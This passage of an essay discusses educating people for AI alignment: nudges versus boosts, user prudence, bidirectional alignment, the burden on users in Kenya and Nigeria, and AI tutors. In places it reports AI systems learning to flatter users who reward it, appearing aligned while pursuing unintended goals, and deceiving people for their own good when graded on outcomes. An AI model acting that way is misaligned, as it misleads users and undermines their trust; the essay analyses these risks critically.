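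Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling nudges from boosts by what happens after a successful intervention is removed. It was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour, and probably a boost if the new behaviour lasts. Boosts also need people's cooperation, so it is hard to boost anyone in secret.

An assistant that always lists small flats first is nudging Nadia. If it teaches her to work out what a house will cost over thirty years, it is boosting her, and she may find that she can afford one. This makes boosts more respectful than nudges but less useful to anyone who wants a particular result. Boosts also take time and effort, so they may help busy people least, whereas a default setting reaches everyone. And a course that teaches a skill can still steer people through its choice of examples, as a budgeting class would if every example ended with somebody regretting an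 expensive house.

### What prudent people could do for alignment

Prudence could make an AI system's task easier even if people wanted just as much. King Midas might have been safer if he had first asked himself what he wanted the gold for. AI systems can help people work this out. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) recommends that they adapt to a user's progress on a task, for example by asking questions when a writer has only a vague idea and writing a draft once there is a full outline. This helps more with wishes that people can put into words when asked than with requirements nobody thinks to mention, such as that getting a mother out of a burning building shouldn't involve throwing her out of it.

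Prudent people could also refuse harmful offers, which would change what AI systems learn. Suppose a share q of users give a flattering answer a score of +1 and the rest give it −1. Its average score is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

If users rate flattery +1 when they like it and −1 when they don't, and six in ten like it, the average rating is 0.2 and training on these ratings makes flattery more common. If education reduces that to four in ten, the average is −0.2 and training makes flattery less common. Kazeev and Phan (2026) think in *Position* that the starting point is unfavourable, because people reward agreement more reliably than correction, especially when the correction threatens their identity or status.

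But a chatbot that can tell users apart, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, can flatter only the people who reward flattery, even if they are a minority. Prudent users therefore mainly protect themselves.

Restraint in what people build and delegate may matter more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, whereas an AI agent takes actions that its user is supposed to authorise. Following an agent's long plan as it is carried out is much harder than judging a web page. A prudent user might therefore delegate smaller tasks, or keep certain decisions for themselves whatever the agent recommends. This is less convenient, and the paper cites early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

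Restraint would help most among the few people who build and fund powerful AI. A school course for everyone would reach them only by chance, and its influence would have to compete with that of large salaries.

Prudence among users cannot repair a misaligned system. If an AI has acquired a goal that nobody intended, it learns from a clear request only what it should appear to be doing. Education is also slow. A child who starts school in 2026 will finish around 2039, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* doubts that AI's capabilities will advance slowly enough even for adults to adapt.

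### Fitting people to machines

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and concludes that most alignment research treats the task as static and one-way. It proposes both aligning AI to humans, by building people's values into machines, and aligning humans to AI, by helping people to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to machines. Aligning humans to AI in this sense changes people's knowledge and habits, but needn't make their wants more modest.

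People can adapt badly to a machine, for example by learning to accept whatever an agent recommends because objecting takes too long. *SPEAR* (2026) therefore denies that human adaptation is alignment in itself, and judges it by whether people's expectations and reliance come to match what the system can do. By this standard, a user who learns to distrust an unreliable agent has made progress, even though the agent's designers might prefer more trust.

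Laukkonen and colleagues make AI literacy part of human flourishing. They compare it with the psychological literacy that helps people handle their emotions and biases. Users should understand in broad terms what AI systems are, how companies train them, and what their blind spots and incentives are. Nadia would have benefited from understanding the incentives. If she had known that the assistant might have learned to reply warmly to get better ratings, she might have noticed when the warmth appeared.

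Knowing about an influence doesn't always remove it, however. People who understand exactly how supermarkets arrange their shelves still buy chocolate at the till.

### Who should do the work?

Asking users to adapt can relieve developers of work they ought to do. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the effort of using systems designed for other places. Of the 385 whose answers they could classify, 52 per cent reported cultural or linguistic problems, such as a system misunderstanding their accent or dialect. Poor connections or expensive data affected 43 per cent, and unreliable or locally irrelevant answers affected 34 per cent.

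Of the people who reported unreliable answers, 91.5 per cent checked what the AI told them, compared with 80.8 per cent of the rest. Checking had little or no connection with infrastructure problems or the effort of learning to phrase requests. This is unsurprising, since checking answers doesn't address problems such as the price of mobile data. The survey can't show that unreliable answers caused the extra checking, but it does suggest that users are already doing a lot of work, some of which falls on people the designers hardly considered.

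Developers can also often do the work more efficiently. If a hundred million people a day each spend a minute checking for the same error, the checking takes about 1.7 million hours a day, while a developer might be able to fix the fault once.

A defender of education can reply that teaching users doesn't excuse developers from making AI safe, just as driving lessons don't excuse a manufacturer from fitting brakes. Users need to know some things however good the system is, since only they can say what they meant or decide which parts of their lives to hand over to it. Well-informed users are also harder to satisfy with excuses, so education may put more pressure on developers. The arrangement would be fair if developers' duties stayed the same however much users learned. The reply is weakest when a company offers education instead of fixing its product.

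### An AI as the teacher

AI tutors could give far more people the patient, individual teaching that schools can rarely provide. In *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments*, Shen (2025) expects them to ask probing questions and adapt their explanations to each student. She also warns that an overly prescriptive system may hold students to a fixed path, and wants humans to review important decisions such as grades.

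Teaching people what to want this way raises more problems for alignment than teaching them arithmetic. If a company trains an AI tutor on pupils' satisfaction, the tutor has an incentive to influence what they want, because contented pupils with small ambitions give good ratings.

Judging the tutor by results instead of ratings creates a different problem, because deception can improve results. Kazeev and Phan observe that exaggerated confidence in a treatment can make patients stick to it, so an AI graded only on outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. A tutor graded on how frugal its pupils became could exaggerate how miserable rich people are. Kazeev and Phan would require the AI to be honest even when lying would help, and let it choose only what to emphasize and when to say it, as an honest doctor does.

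Laukkonen and colleagues ask whether an AI acts as a scaffold for growth or a crutch. They would count a tutor as successful if it helped someone complete a task and build the skills to do it alone later. A comparable test for a tutor that shapes what pupils want would be whether, after some months without it, they could still question and reject what they had learned.

An AI may also be unable to teach values by example. Aristotle's pupils and Callard's aspirants learn a value partly from people who already live by it. An AI tutor can explain Seneca better than most teachers can, but it can't show a student how to live modestly or generously, because it has no salary to turn down or spare room to offer a friend. Schools could use AI tutors to explain ideas and set exercises, and leave lessons about what to want mainly to parents, teachers and friends, who disagree with one another and whose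 lives a child can see.
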